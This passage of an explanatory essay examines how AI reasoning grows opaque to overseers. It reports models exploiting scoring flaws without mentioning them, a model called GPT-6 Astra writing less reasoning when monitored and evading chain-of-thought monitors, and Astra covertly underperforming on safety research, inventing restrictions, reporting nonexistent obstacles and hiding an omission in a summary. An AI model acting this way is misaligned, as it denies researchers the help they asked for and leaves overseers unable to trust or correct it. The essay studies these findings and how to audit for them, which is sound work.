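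"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025) reports how often models acknowledged using a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both did so less often on harder questions. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

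A model can fail this test without hiding anything, just as a shopper may not know that the music in the shop affected what she bought. An observer who relied on the text to monitor the model would miss the influence whether or not the model was hiding it.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that as models become more capable, they will generally get better at opaque reasoning, which is reasoning they don't write down. It also describes a separate cause, network design. If a network could pass rich internal signals back to itself instead of words, which researchers call "neuralese", much of its thinking would never appear as text. The essay expects designs to move in this direction, though developers could decline to build them. It leaves open how much of future systems' reasoning will be opaque.

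### A better poker face

The clearest measurements across generations come from OpenAI, which tested how well its models can control their own chains of thought. It gave them more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter their reasoning in some way, which might mean leaving out a certain word. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the words and pieces of words that models write in:

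| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI would prefer low scores on this test. The test measures an ability that a model might never use to deceive anyone, but observers learn less by watching a model that has it, just as poker players learn less by watching an opponent who can keep a straight face at will.

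In tests, Astra sometimes wrote much less in its chain of thought when OpenAI said it was monitoring it. In some of its successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all, only commands to software tools. When researchers told Astra to evade monitors, its reasoning became even less useful for monitoring.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because on other tasks the model has to write in order to think. That fits Bensinger's report that Astra can't yet consistently hide its methods on more complicated problems. But a more capable model needs to write less to solve the same problem, so models should become able to do more tasks without writing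 out their reasoning.

OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol did. Astra may have produced fewer flags because it behaves better. But if the flags depended partly on what Astra wrote in its reasoning, it could also have produced fewer because it had learned to write less incriminating reasoning.

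Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a network runs some of its layers repeatedly and so does more computation between one written word and the next. OpenAI attributes little or none of the loss to this technique, though outsiders have trouble checking that. The trend continued with the next version, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that this version is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The new version also showed more signs of knowing when researchers were testing it, and more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its own work.

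This source of opacity appears to be growing quickly. The tests by Lanham, Chen and OpenAI all found that written reasoning can leave out a great deal, but they measure different things, so their results can't be read as a single trend. Only OpenAI's test compares recent generations, and it shows a steep change, though it covers just three models from one company. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought. That means relying more on the internal monitoring tools that Anthropic's team doesn't yet trust as a primary defence.

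### Worse work without a word

When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to the AI news site Transformer. Since 20 August, some of its researchers had been complaining of similar behaviour. They said Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One spent days trying to get Astra to help evaluate how models sabotage work, made no progress, and then got results quickly with a different model.

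OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes it in detail. The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like research on making AI safer and the other like research on making it more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two.

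The researchers next removed groups of attempts to see what the gap depended on:

| Attempts counted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without those where Astra wrote that it would secretly hold back | 4.7 |
| Also without those where it wrote of even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that searched for a written decision to hold back would therefore have found attempts that account for very little of the gap. One that searched for passing doubts would have found attempts that account for most of it, but would also have flagged a lot of honest work. The table doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor performance, because Astra may have expressed doubts mostly on tasks it would have done badly for other reasons.

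Records of everyday use by OpenAI's staff show a similar pattern. In 0.25 per cent of safety-related requests, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to help less without telling the user, compared with 0.11 per cent of requests for capabilities research. Ethical doubts appeared for 7.9 per cent of safety-related requests and 2.9 per cent of capabilities requests. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included another model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

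Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report, which found that in most of the sessions that first worried researchers, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors flagged nothing. Telling Astra to be careful widened the performance gap by half. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution about work that looks risky, such as training a model to evade monitors. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities to affect its own release, but it couldn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

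OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six points by the end. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that training scored covert underperformance relatively generously. One set of training examples also made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. The gap disappeared when researchers subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model's weights, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

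The investigators had every weight in the network, its training records, and as many copies as they wanted. They could eliminate the gap but couldn't explain what caused it, which is about as clear a case of opacity as current models offer. This doesn't show that greater capability produced the gap. One model had it and its predecessor didn't, and what OpenAI did learn points more to particular training choices than to general ability.

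The case is more encouraging about detection. Staff noticed that the work was bad, and the paired tasks then revealed a difference that neither the monitors nor most of the written reasoning had shown. Such comparisons don't require access to the model's reasons, but someone has to suspect what to compare. They also become less reliable if a model can recognise a test.

### What outsiders may inspect

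People outside an AI company can see less of its models than its staff can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice. It also listed reasons for doubt, including that the models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believed, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

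METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed this evidence in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

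This review is fairly light. It is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Its reasoning is still directly relevant to whether opacity matters more as models improve. If people believe a system is safe because it couldn't do much damage, they don't need to see its motives until it becomes able to do a lot of damage, and then they need to even if its workings are no more obscure than before.

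The review also shows that limited access can mislead even careful readers. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since given METR much closer access, but the public has seen little of what METR found. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring, and METR stated that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the report.

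The two reports don't establish a trend, because they cover different subjects. The spring report was about AI agents escaping their developers' control, and the autumn one was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is a more obvious trade secret. Still, there is reason to expect more secrecy of this kind. As models do more of the research that improves the next models, the best evidence of what they can do will also be information that competitors want.

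People could choose to remove the opacity that comes from withheld evidence, unlike the opacity that comes from foreign concepts or unwritten thoughts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk about auditors "verifying" safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She wants the underlying evidence published so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's autumn assessment often had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is missing but can't interpret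 it themselves.
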